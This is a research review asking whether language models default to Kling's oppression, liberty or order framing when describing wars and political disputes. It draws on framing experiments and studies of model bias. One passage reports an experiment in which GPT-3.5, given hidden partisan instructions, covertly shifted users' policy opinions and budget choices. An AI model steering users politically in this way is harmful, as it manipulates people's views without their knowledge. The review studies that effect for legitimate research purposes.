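# Oppression, liberty or order: which moral frame language models use by default to describe contested conflicts

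## What are the three moral languages, and what would it mean for a model to have a default?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a user asks one about a war or a political quarrel, it has to describe the events in some set of terms, and the opposing sides often disagree about which terms to use. The American economist Arnold Kling has argued since 2013 that politically engaged Americans use one of three moral vocabularies: oppressors against the oppressed, liberty against coercion, or civilization against barbarism. It is not yet known whether language models also default to one of the three when nobody suggests one. No published study appears to have sorted their descriptions of conflicts by Kling's categories, so the evidence has to come from related research on framing, moral values and political bias.

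*The Three Languages of Politics* (Kling, 2017) describes the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in each of the three languages, and the descriptions differ widely. In the conservative reading, Israel shares American values, Palestinian terrorism is nihilistic, and supporting Israel means defending civilization. In the progressive reading, the Palestinians live with political and economic hardship, Israeli policy is responsible for much of it, and supporting that policy means backing the oppressors. In the libertarian reading, which favours neither side, the Palestinian government is corrupt, Israel is militaristic, and American aid to Israel means taxing Americans by force to prop up a coercive government abroad, so the United States should stay out.

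A reader could accept most of the facts in all three readings (there is terrorism, there is hardship, American taxes do pay for the aid), yet each reading could lead to a different policy. The readings differ mostly in which facts each one emphasizes.

### Frames and what they do

Communication scholars call this kind of selection framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as choosing certain aspects of a situation and giving them extra salience in a text, which means making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Many sentences in a text do none of these. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, judged them as atheistic aggression and endorsed US support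 for the other side.

Kling's readings sort fairly well by Entman's four functions, though he did not write them with Entman in mind. In the table and from here on, the oppression axis, the liberty axis and the order axis refer to Kling's three vocabularies, with the order axis standing for civilization against barbarism.

| | Oppression axis (progressive) | Liberty axis (libertarian) | Order axis (conservative) |
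|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Palestinians' political and economic hardship | A corrupt government on one side, militarism on the other | Terrorism against a country that shares American values |
| Cause | Israeli policy | Coercive governments, one of them with American money behind it | The nihilism of the terrorists |
| Moral judgement | Backing Israel's current policies means backing oppressors | Taxing Americans to fund a coercive state is itself coercion | Backing the Palestinians means promoting barbarism |
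| Remedy | Stand up for the Palestinians | American nonintervention | Support Israel |

The fit is loose in places, since Kling's conservative reading hardly separates the problem from its cause and only the libertarian one names a definite policy. The omissions are at least as informative. The progressive version doesn't mention terrorism, the conservative version doesn't mention Palestinian hardship, and only the libertarian version mentions the American taxpayer. Entman held that such omissions may guide an audience as much as what a text includes. He also complained that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because a few opposing facts scattered through a story do not amount to a second interpretation. A chatbot's answer could likewise convey one dominant frame even if it avoids every loaded word and adds a sentence beginning "critics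 argue".

Researchers still use Entman's four elements. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies them to American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic, and distinguishes frames that belong to a single issue from generic frames that carry over from one issue to another. Kling's axes are generic, since he applies the same three to the Holocaust, tax reform, mortgage lending and soda taxes. We can therefore use them to compare a model's account of Gaza with its account of a riot in an American city. But Kunjar and colleagues note that analysis with generic frames can be superficial, and "oppression axis" is a thin summary of an argument about settlements or water rights.

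### What Kling claims, and for whom

Kling's *Can We Improve Political Discourse?* (2019) briefly defines the three evils. Oppression occurs when a more powerful group abuses another, as under Jim Crow segregation. Barbarism means acts that were once common and now seem abhorrent, such as torture and pillage. Coercion means getting people to act under threat of violence, and his example is paying taxes. Nearly everyone opposes all three, but progressives, conservatives and libertarians differ in which one they focus on, and each camp tends to accuse the other two of siding with the evil it focuses on.

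Kling's claim is about how people talk. He denies that the axes explain why anyone becomes a progressive or a conservative, or that people think only in terms of their preferred axis. According to the publisher's page for *The Three Languages of Politics*, the first edition left this unclear and the second clarified it. This restriction makes the theory easier to apply to language models, because anyone can examine a model's wording without first deciding whether the model believes anything. Kling also says that people use their axis to show loyalty to a political tribe and to raise their standing in it. This part of the theory applies less well to a language model, which has no such standing to protect, so if a model leans on one axis, it must do so for another reason.

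Kling says that progressives see certain groups as intrinsically oppressors or oppressed, so using the oppression axis involves more than noticing oppression. His example is Fidel Castro, though he says progressive sympathy for the Cuban Revolution confuses him. A progressive might readily concede that Castro committed oppression but be reluctant to class him as an oppressor, because he took the side of the oppressed. Conservative speakers whom students shout down on campus may call their treatment oppression, but progressives would not agree that conservatives are an oppressed class. So a sentence like "Castro jailed his opponents" describes an oppressive act without using the axis. "Castro freed Cuba's poor from the landowners" does use it, but counting occurrences of the word "oppression" would miss it.

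Kling limits his three-axis model to politically aware, present-day Americans and says he did not design it for other periods or countries. He does apply it to foreign wars, but only to how Americans argue about them. Applying the axes to a chatbot's account of Kashmir, perhaps in Hindi, goes beyond anything he claims. Used this way, the axes become labels for passages of text. Whether they are useful as labels is a separate question, and Kling's own test of the model and his hesitation over a fourth, populist axis are both relevant to it.

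Kling's own position also matters, because he is a libertarian who admits, in *Conservative vs. Progressive Takes on Hamas and Israel*, that he has a hard time being charitable to progressives on that war. He cautions in his book that its sample reactions are hypothetical and may not match what people in each camp would say. A progressive asked to write the progressive reading of the conflict might well include international law, which Kling does not.

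### The axis and the side

In this report, a contested conflict is any dispute in which large groups of people disagree about who is in the wrong, including wars, territorial disputes, and domestic disputes over matters such as policing or protest. Kling discusses one domestic case, Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police violence. In his account, progressives see white police, or white society at large, as oppressors. Conservatives see criminal suspects and unruly demonstrators as barbarians, and the police as defenders of civilization. Libertarians object to lawmakers who criminalize harmless activities and to police who use excessive force. The oppression and liberty axes both lead to criticism of the police in this case.

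The axis a text uses is distinct from the party it favours, though the two often go together and are easy to confuse. Which party a text favours depends on whom it casts as victim, villain or hero. *Claude does TLP*, an essay that Anthropic's model Claude wrote from Kling's course material and that Kling published unedited, describes each political language as a fixed way of assigning these roles, and treats the progressive and conservative accounts of Gaza as near mirror images. In his own post on the Hamas war, Kling borrows a cruder picture from psychology, in which people in a moral conflict tend to see one side as a robot that makes all the choices and feels nothing, and the other as a baby that feels everything and makes no choices.

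But the same moral language can be used against either side, even in this conflict. Kling warns that calling Israel civilized can backfire on its defenders, because people may then expect restraint from it and call it barbaric when they see none. A writer for the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this kind of argument about Gaza, using the language Kling associates with conservatives to criticize Israel: "war against civilians is war on civilization." Kling describes a similar split among conservatives in the 2016 American election, when one faction saw Donald Trump as a threat to the Constitution and civil discourse, while another saw Hillary Clinton as the greater threat to civilization.

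Opposing sides can both use the oppression axis, as they do when they accuse each other of genocide, a charge that usually presents one people as the persecutor of another. Ukraine went to the International Court of Justice in February 2022 to contest Russia's allegation of genocide in eastern Ukraine, and in December 2025 the court admitted eight Russian counter-claims, as Solomakha (2026) recounts in *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v. Russia Genocide Case*. The court did not rule in that order on whether the counter-claims are true. Ukraine's supporters also accuse Russia of genocide. UNITED24 Media's *International Court of Justice Grants Russia's Counterclaim in Genocide Case With Ukraine* includes a photograph of a protester in London with a placard that reads "Stop genocide in Ukraine".

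People who use different moral languages can still reach the same verdict. In Kling's account of the Holocaust, conservatives, progressives and libertarians all condemn the Nazis but draw different lessons. Conservatives blame the collapse of traditional institutions, progressives blame ethnic prejudice, and libertarians blame faith in an all-encompassing state.

A test showing that a model sympathizes with one party therefore does not reveal which axis the model uses. Most existing tests of political bias measure positions or sympathies, so they provide only indirect evidence about the axes.

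### What counts as a default

A model's default axis is the one it uses most, beyond some stated baseline, when the prompt suggests none. Choosing a baseline and writing a prompt that suggests no axis are both harder than they seem.

If a user asks how Israel should respond to barbarism and the model's answer talks about barbarism, the model may just be following the user's wording, so the answer is poor evidence of a default. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly wording of this kind moves ten language models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One treatment asked the same question in two vocabularies, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change of terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for models whose weights anyone can download,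 compared with 4.2% for closed commercial models. Loaded premises had a larger average effect than loaded terms, 1.14 points against 0.74 on a five-point scale. These are shifts in stance, but it is fairly safe to infer that the moral vocabulary of an answer would shift as well. No prompt is perfectly neutral, because the user has to call the conflict something. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their control questions from national election surveys, which they describe as the closest available approximation to a neutral baseline.

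Whether a model has a default depends on the baseline. Suppose that, in a model's accounts of some war, half of the sentences that use any axis use the oppression axis. That is a clear default compared with an even three-way split, but not compared with newspapers that cover the same war and also use the oppression axis in half of such sentences. Neither baseline is the correct one, but a claim about a default means little unless it states the baseline.

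Two recent studies state the baseline against which they compare models. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models neutral questions such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" and measured how much emphasis each answer gave to arguments from a fixed list. On economic topics the list held 41 left-leaning arguments and 36 right-leaning ones, so a model that treated every argument alike would score slightly to the left, at +0.063. They report each model's score beside that figure. All eight models leaned left on economic questions and libertarian on social ones. But "libertarian" in that study means the opposite of authoritarian, which is different from Kling's liberty axis. An argument could count as libertarian because it objects that a law falls hardest on a minority, which is the vocabulary of oppression.

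Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, used a different baseline, the models themselves before the later stages of training. They gave eight families of models the same prompts about climate solutions before and after those stages, and tracked which topics gained or lost prominence. This comparison can show what the later training changed, but not whether the models were already lopsided before it.

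The choice of conflicts matters as much as the baseline. In an early blog post, *It is Sometimes Appropriate…*, Kling gave an example that suits each axis: slavery for oppression, remorseless murderers for barbarism, and taxes that fund political favours for coercion. If a model describes slavery in terms of oppressors and oppressed, that doesn't show it has a default. A default would have to appear across many conflicts, including some where another axis fits at least as well. A model may have no default if it spreads its moral language evenly or mostly reports casualty figures and dates.

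### Where a default could come from

Developers train a language model in two broad stages, and either could affect how it usually describes things. In initial training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and so picks up how people usually write about a subject. Post-training then shapes how it answers. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and continues with preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked.

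In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the initial training documents of three open models, and also the post-training documents of one of them, OLMo 3. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the documents correlated strongly with the positions of the models (0.88 on average), in most cases even before post-training. Law and order had the weakest signal in both the data and the answers. These correlations do not prove that the documents caused the positions. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) provides better evidence on cause. It describes further training of models of two sizes on political text from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, the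 rival encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, remained more receptive to left-wing users in debate after training on Wikipedia text, but was more receptive to right-wing users after training on Grokipedia text.

Post-training can also shift a model's positions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two different sets of sample answers and then asked it about immigration. Training on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on synthetic instructions barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Preference optimization afterwards changed little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets express much the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues used answers that contrasted more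 sharply, it did change the model's positions. All three studies measured positions or receptiveness, and none looked at moral vocabulary. If post-training also shifts vocabulary, two models with the same initial training could still describe the same war along different axes.

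## Does the frame of a conflict change what readers think?

A default axis would matter little if readers formed the same opinion of a conflict under any moral frame. Political scientists have tested the effect of framing with news stories, and one of their best-known experiments compared frames similar to the liberty and order axes. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed participants one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist group. One story treated the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. A second experiment, which used a simulated electronic news service, gave the same result.

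The free speech story is close to Kling's liberty axis because it is about whether the authorities should stop people from speaking. The public order story is a milder version of the order axis, with disruption in place of barbarism. Neither story used the oppression axis, though a story could easily present the Klan as the persecutor of Black Americans. So the experiment bears fairly directly on two of the three axes, at least for Americans watching the news. A viewer can think the Klan has a right to march and still despise it, so the result does not show that the free speech story made viewers more sympathetic to the Klan.

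Nelson and colleagues also looked into why the stories had this effect. One obvious explanation is that a story about free speech brings free speech to mind, so viewers think of it first when someone asks them about the Klan. But the stories did not change how readily either free speech or public order came to mind. They changed how important viewers thought public order was. Researchers often write this kind of explanation as a weighted sum:

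attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad the rally looks on one consideration, and each w is the weight a person gives to that consideration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer scores the rally +3 on free speech and −3 on public order. With equal weights of 0.5, the two cancel out. If a news story shifts the weights to 0.3 for free speech and 0.7 for public order, the viewer's attitude falls to −1.2, although both scores are unchanged.

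If frames work this way, a chatbot could shift its users' opinions by dwelling on one consideration more than another, without saying anything false or offering an opinion of its own. But a frame should then have little effect on someone who doesn't care about the value it emphasizes.

### What happens when frames compete

Participants in the Klan experiment each saw only one frame. Sniderman and Theriault objected to this kind of design in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), because in real politics people usually hear from both sides. In their own survey experiments, one of which also concerned an extremist group's rally, respondents got one frame, the opposing frame or both. A single frame pulled opinions in its direction. Respondents who got both frames tended to choose the side that fitted their existing values.

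Chong and Druckman also examined how persuasive each frame is. For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they had people rate frames in advance, sorted the frames into strong and weak, and gave other participants different combinations. Strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. A strong frame outweighed a weak one, and repeating the weak frame did little to help it. A weak frame sometimes backfired when people saw it alongside a strong one. "Strong" here means only that people find the frame persuasive, which may have little to do with whether the argument is good.

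A chatbot user who gets only one reading of a riot is in much the same position as a viewer who saw only one Klan story. If the chatbot gives two or three readings, the user's own values should have more influence on what the user thinks. But this depends on the readings being of similar strength, and a chatbot could easily give a vivid account of police oppression followed by one weak sentence about the need for order. Judging by Chong and Druckman's results, that sentence might do nothing for the order axis, or might make it look worse than if the chatbot had left it out. Whether giving several frames counts as neutral is a separate question. The strength of an axis probably also varies with the audience and the conflict, so a researcher couldn't measure it once and use the same figure everywhere.

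Other experiments suggest that a frame's effect depends on who delivers it. Druckman's *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001) found that frames influenced people only when they came from a source that people considered credible. Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who Said What?*, returned to the Klan rally and concluded that it matters whether the source of a frame shares the reader's identity. When participants saw competing frames at the same time, the results only partly supported the researchers' hypotheses. It is hard to say what this implies for a chatbot, which belongs to no party but which some users may still see as on one side.

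The people in a story can matter as much as the moral language. LSE's *Americans' support for freedom of speech depends on who's doing the speaking* (2017) describes an experiment by David Doherty and James Stancliffe, who varied the details of a news story about an arrest over something a person said. Participants were less tolerant of the speech when the report characterized it as advocating violence and when the speaker was apparently Arabic. An experiment on the axes would need to keep the parties fixed while varying the language, or researchers could mistake a reaction to the people for a reaction to the frame.

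### Talking to a biased model

Findings about news may not carry over to chatbots because chatbot users, unlike newspaper readers, can ask follow-up questions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, talk live with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Depending on their group, participants talked to a neutral control version or to one that hidden instructions had made liberal or conservative. They didn't know that the model might be biased.

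In one task, participants gave their opinions on fairly obscure policies before and after discussing them with a model. One such policy was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. On policies that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger conservative shift as those who talked to the control model (a regression coefficient of 0.98). Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved the other way, with a coefficient of −0.79. On policies that liberals tend to support, the conservative model roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger conservative shift in both parties.

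In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, got the model's feedback, discussed it and then settled on a final version.

| Average change in share of budget, in percentage points | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
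| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These are sizeable changes for a short conversation, and they went against the participants' own party. Only the Republicans' change on veterans was small enough to be consistent with no change. About 54% of the participants who talked to a biased model recognized the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognizing it protected them, but they caution that the sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

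Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations for persuasion techniques and frames. The techniques did not differ significantly between the three versions of the model, which all relied heavily on techniques such as appeals to values and to authority. The frames did differ, and this is the most relevant result for the axes. Compared with the control, the conservative model's most distinctive frames were policy evaluation, security and defence, and health and safety, with phrases such as "the safety of our citizens". The liberal model's were fairness and equality, and economics, with phrases such as "our most vulnerable residents".

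Mapping these onto the order and oppression axes is a loose inference. Helping vulnerable residents is a concern about need, and it fits the oppression axis only if someone is to blame for their situation. A city budget also has no villain unless one of the speakers names one. More seriously, the biased models expressed opinions as well as choosing frames, and 48% of participants in the budget task directly asked the model for its opinion. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from the frames. To find out, a researcher would have to hold the model's recommendation constant and vary only the moral language.

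The control model's results may better show the effect of a default. On the policies that liberals tend to support, the liberal model had no more effect than the control, because the control had already moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The control had declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a standard political test, so a model that rarely states opinions may still change people's views. Alternatively, since every participant talked to some version of the model, perhaps anyone who learns a little about multifamily housing, one of the policies in question, comes to like it more. Fisher and colleagues suggest that partisans lack settled positions on such obscure issues and may respond to whichever aspect seems most salient.

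### Reading news that a model has rewritten

People also read model-written text outside conversations, for instance when a newsroom or browser uses a model to rewrite an article. Two studies from 2026 measured what readers think of such text, which is not quite the same as what they think of the conflict.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used language models to make liberal news headlines more acceptable to conservatives. Replacing loaded words with milder synonyms had no detectable effect on conservative readers. When the models instead reframed the issue itself, conservatives rated the headlines as less biased, more trustworthy, more comprehensive and more deserving of consideration, and liberal readers showed no backlash. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, by contrast, found that a change of terms alone can reverse a model's stance. Readers may be less sensitive to single words than models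 are, but this is only a guess because the two studies measured such different things. The models in *Can AI Debias the News?* also overestimated how well their rewrites worked, so asking a model how readers will react is a poor substitute for asking readers.

The results in *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) are harder to interpret. The researchers used language models to produce four versions of real political news articles, with either neutral or extreme emotional language and either balanced or one-sided framing. Each version went to 45 American readers, 180 in all, and another 45 read an original article. According to the abstract, extreme language lowered trust and increased negative emotions, while framing had "more nuanced effects". The introduction nearly reverses this emphasis, reporting that emotional language changed little and that framing had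 a more substantial influence on perceived bias. With 45 people per version, the experiment could have detected only fairly large differences between any two versions, so it would be unwise to rely on either statement.

Khatiwada and colleagues also found that balanced articles in extreme language struck readers as especially biased. They connect this with the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans to see even balanced coverage as slanted against them. If that is right, a chatbot that tries to present both sides by stating the oppression reading and the order reading in extreme language could annoy everybody, even if it doesn't change their opinions of the conflict. Framing in this experiment meant how many sides an article presented, so the results provide no evidence about which of Kling's axes readers respond to.

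A model can also influence people by explaining how someone else has framed an issue. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) asked ten annotators to choose the main frame of ten news texts about migration and then read a small Llama model's reasons for its own choice. The annotators rated the logic of its reasons 4.1 out of 5 on average, and often found them sensible even where the model had picked a different frame. The researchers see this as useful for prompting reflection, but warn that such explanations can also subtly sway people's judgement. Ten annotators are too few to estimate how often that happens.

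### What models do to the news by default

In most of these experiments, researchers told a model how to slant or rewrite something. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a user just presses the summary button. The researchers used Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser to collect 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. A language model rated the political slant of each article and summary, including slant from framing.

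| | Articles with the trait whose summaries toned it down | Articles without it whose summaries added it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

On every topic, including the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, the browsers reduced political bias more often than they introduced it. By default, then, these products mostly tone the news down, but they don't necessarily remove its frame. About two thirds of the slanted articles kept their slant in summary, and a summary can drop an article's angry tone but still present the same side as the villain. A flatter tone might lower the moral load, which is the proportion of all sentences that use any of the three axes, but Xia and colleagues did not measure that.

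The softening was also uneven. The browsers toned down 41.2% of articles that favoured the Republicans but only 22.6% of articles hostile to them, whereas the two figures were nearly equal for the Democrats. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how the original articles express their partisanship rather than a bias in the browsers. Given the difference between anger and fear, summaries might also weaken the oppression axis more than the order axis if stories of oppression tend to rely on anger and stories of disorder on fear. This is speculation, but coding the articles and summaries for the axes would be a fairly easy way to check it.

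Xia and colleagues studied texts, not readers, so their results don't show whether calmer summaries produce calmer opinions. The other experiments don't settle whether a model's default moral frame changes what readers think. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions immediately after conversations that averaged about five exchanges, with models that often stated a view. A model with a default moral frame might never state a view, and its users might consult it about many conflicts over several years.

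Research on news suggests that a chatbot's framing could have either a small effect on opinion or a large one. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman gave people opposing messages days or weeks apart, on subjects including the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law whose opponents stress civil liberties. Most people favored the most recent message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, though people who thought about the messages more carefully had more stable opinions. The effect of a single chatbot answer might fade in the same way, especially if the user also reads newspapers that describe the conflict differently. But someone who asks the same chatbot about a war every morning would keep getting the same frame, and it would usually be the most recent one they had seen.

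## Are the three axes a sound way to sort descriptions of conflict?

To identify a chatbot's default moral frame, we need categories that different people can apply to the same answers with similar results. Kling's three axes are easy to remember, but hardly anyone has tried them on actual texts. The only published test appears to be his own, from 2013, which he describes in an appendix to *The Three Languages of Politics*.

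### Kling's fifteen columns

In late January 2013, Kling took five recent columns each by the progressive E. J. Dionne, the conservative Victor Davis Hanson and the libertarian Nick Gillespie. He marked the passages that used any of the axes and decided that the passages supported his model. Each columnist used the expected axis many times and the others less often, usually sarcastically and "never with enthusiasm". The table counts the passages Kling reprinted.

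| | Oppression axis | Liberty axis | Order axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dionne | 5 | 0 | 1, half-hearted |
| Hanson | 1, sarcastic | 2 | 17, one of which also mocks the oppression axis |
| Gillespie | 0 | 16 | 1, which he tries to rebut |

These numbers are less decisive than they look, because Kling knew whose columns he was reading and what he expected to find. He warns that doing all the work himself left plenty of room for confirmation bias. He also points out that the Newtown school shooting, the biggest recent news story, had skewed the columns toward gun control. Americans already argue about guns in terms of criminals and government power, so the topic may have suited the three-axes model unusually well.

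Some of Kling's classifications are debatable. He put Hanson's view that homeowners should have the right to weapons as good as those of criminals under the order axis, although it could easily go under liberty. He put Dionne's complaint that gun lobbies don't care what the public thinks under oppression, although a populist of either party could have written it. In three of his sixteen liberty passages, Gillespie mocks the idea that privately owned guns protect Americans from tyranny. Kling notes this but still counts them, so he treats a writer as using an axis even when the writer is arguing against a claim that belongs to it. He also doesn't record how much of each column used no axis, so his results roughly measure each writer's axis share but don't measure moral load.

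Kling's own habits of thought may have affected how he read the 17 passages from Hanson. *My Political Fortune Cookie* says that he cannot think of any issue he views in terms of oppressors and oppressed, and that he often thinks in terms of civilization and barbarism. He might therefore notice the order axis more readily than the oppression axis. He also writes that his libertarian conclusions owe less to the liberty axis than to his belief that people overrate politics and underrate markets, which makes him something of an exception to his own model.

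Kling proposed two better tests. One was a survey with statements written in the language of each axis, to see how well people's choices separate self-described progressives, conservatives and libertarians. The other, which the economist Tyler Cowen suggested, would divide the work between two people. The first would choose the columnists and classify their politics. The second would receive a random selection of columns, without anything that identified the writer, and mark every passage that used an axis. Only then would anyone compare the markings with the writers' politics. Nobody appears to have published these or any other tests of the three axes since 2013.

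In an early blog post, Kling argues that the axes also help predict which threats each side will exaggerate, a claim researchers could check. He expects conservatives to exaggerate how far a practice leads to barbarism, as when they treat illegal immigrants as a threat to civilization on the grounds that such immigrants are lawbreakers by definition. He expects progressives to exaggerate how neatly people divide into oppressors and oppressed. *And the Next Thing You Know*, a set of studies of slippery-slope arguments, offers a little indirect evidence for the prediction about conservatives. It reports that they find such arguments more logical than liberals do, but its examples include breaking a diet and leaving a living room untidy, which have little to do with barbarism.

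### Evidence from psychology and political speech

Research on whom people regard as vulnerable gives the oppression axis some support. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues ran twelve studies of American moral disagreement, with more than 6,000 participants according to the University at Buffalo (2026). They argue that everyone wants to protect the vulnerable but people disagree about who is vulnerable. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), describes liberals as dividing the moral world into "vulnerable victims and invulnerable oppressors", which is very close to Kling's account of progressives. Conservatives tended to see everyone as about equally at risk.

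The result fits Kling's conservatives less well, because his order axis also divides people into two kinds, civilized people and barbarians. Someone can think that all people are equally easy to hurt and still think that some are more dangerous, so the result doesn't contradict this division, but it doesn't support it either. Liberals and conservatives also differ less than Kling's categories imply. PsyPost reports that people at both political extremes ranked groups' vulnerability in the same order, with transgender people and immigrants above police officers, but that liberals saw larger gaps between them. The studies are only indirect evidence about the axes, because they compared liberals with conservatives without testing the liberty axis, and they measured judgements rather than wording.

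Political scientists have tested the broader idea that left and right use different moral words, with mixed results. Kraft (2018) found that American liberals and conservatives relied on different moral considerations when they explained their political opinions in their own words. Wang and Inbar describe earlier results on politicians as inconsistent and dependent on which dictionary of moral words the researchers used. In *Broadening the study of morality in multiparty settings through a novel dictionary*, Husson (2024) looked at party manifestos from 31 elections in nine European countries and found that some kinds of moral language varied with ideology and others with the issue.

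One reason for the inconsistency may be that opponents use the same words to mean different things. Kraft and Klemmensen (2023), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, compared the sentences around moral words in American and British political speeches, leaving out the moral words. Left and right used similar words in systematically different contexts, and the difference seemed larger when politicians spoke to their own supporters. We would therefore most expect to find Kling's pattern in newspaper columnists with a loyal readership. A chatbot writes for anyone who types a question, so its moral language could well be vaguer.

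### Do progressives and conservatives recognize themselves?

Some readers object that the axes are a libertarian's idea of what other people think. The blogger Bicking (2019), who often calls himself a liberal, finds the model helpful for understanding others but does not see himself in it. He writes that he does not tell himself stories about oppressors and oppressed when deciding how he feels about something. He proposes another axis, progress versus superstition, for technocrats like himself. He also doubts the liberty axis because anarchists and libertarians both seem to value freedom over coercion but express their politics very differently.

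Restricting the model to how people talk is a partial answer, but Kling added that restriction later. In his early post *It is Sometimes Appropriate…*, he wrote that the three groups "view politics" along different axes. Bicking's account of his private reasoning counts against that version but not the later one, which is harder to refute because introspection is no longer evidence against it. Only studies of what people write or find persuasive could count against the later version, and so far the only such evidence is the fifteen columns.

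Kling proposes judging descriptions of other people's politics by the ideological Turing test, a term coined by the economist Bryan Caplan. In this thought experiment, someone pretends to hold an ideology in front of its adherents and passes if they take him for one of their own. Kling uses it to criticize Jason Brennan, who wrote that one American camp advocates a police state and the other a nanny state. Conservatives would not embrace someone who advocated a police state. Kling thinks that someone who used the three axes would do better, if he also understood each group's attitudes to human nature, science and markets, and chose oppressed groups that progressives accept as oppressed. This is a reasonable guess, but Kling never tested it on any progressives or conservatives. He also concedes that people tend to overestimate how well they understand their opponents, and that he probably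 does too.

The word "liberty" is also ambiguous. Kling originally called this axis freedom and coercion, but changed the name after a reader pointed out that all three groups care about freedom. The new name doesn't entirely solve the problem, because left and right both talk about liberty but often mean different things by it, as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2012) remarked in an online discussion. The right is more vocal about being left alone, and the left about having the dignity and welfare to make use of one's liberty. When a progressive says that a checkpoint deprives people of their freedom, the word "freedom" isn't enough to tell whether they are using the oppression axis or the liberty axis.

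Professional critics have been gentler. When Kling presented the model in the online journal Cato Unbound in 2019, all three respondents added to it and none rejected it. Jonathan Rauch, of the Brookings Institution, called his response a friendly amendment and blamed polarization more on weak institutions and bad incentives than on individuals. The political scientist Donald Downs added "emotional correctness", in which protecting people's feelings becomes a reason to restrict speech. Nikki Usher, who studies journalism, argued that big-city reporters behaved like Kling's conservatives when they portrayed rural Trump voters as barbaric. Kling disagreed because he thought such people see the voters as backward, and that their usual insults, such as "racist", belong to the oppression axis. So Kling and a sympathetic scholar who had just read his definitions assigned the same kind of language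 to different axes, which suggests the definitions need to be more precise.

### Populism and the missing fourth axis

Kling has found populism the hardest thing to fit into his scheme. In the 2017 edition he admitted that the three axes did little to explain Donald Trump's success, and he proposed a new one, "Bobo versus anti-Bobo". "Bobo" is short for bourgeois bohemian, the journalist David Brooks's name for a cosmopolitan elite that enjoys foreign travel and cultural diversity. In Kling's account, Trump's supporters distrusted foreign people and cultures, but above all they distrusted and resented the Bobos. He counts the kinds of progressives, conservatives and libertarians he describes as subsets of the Bobos. If he is right, the three axes cover arguments within an educated class but leave out the conflict between that class and much of the country.

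By 2019 Kling had doubts about a fourth axis. He wrote that nearly everyone agrees oppression, barbarism and coercion are bad, but not that it is bad to be elite or to oppose elites. He also thought populists know much better what they are against than what they are for. Usher urged him to keep the axis but recast it as cosmopolitans against locals, referring more to people's outlook than to where they live.

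In an essay that Kling published in 2026, Claude suggests "brokenism" instead. The term comes from Alana Newhouse, the editor of *Tablet* magazine. Fair Harvard's *Brokenism* summarizes her argument that the important division in America is between people committed to the existing institutions and people who think those institutions are fundamentally broken. Brokenists can be on the left, where they think the system is corrupt at the root, or on the right, where they want to dismantle the "deep state". Claude leaves open whether brokenism is a fourth language, a dimension that cuts across the others, or the order axis turned against a country's own institutions.

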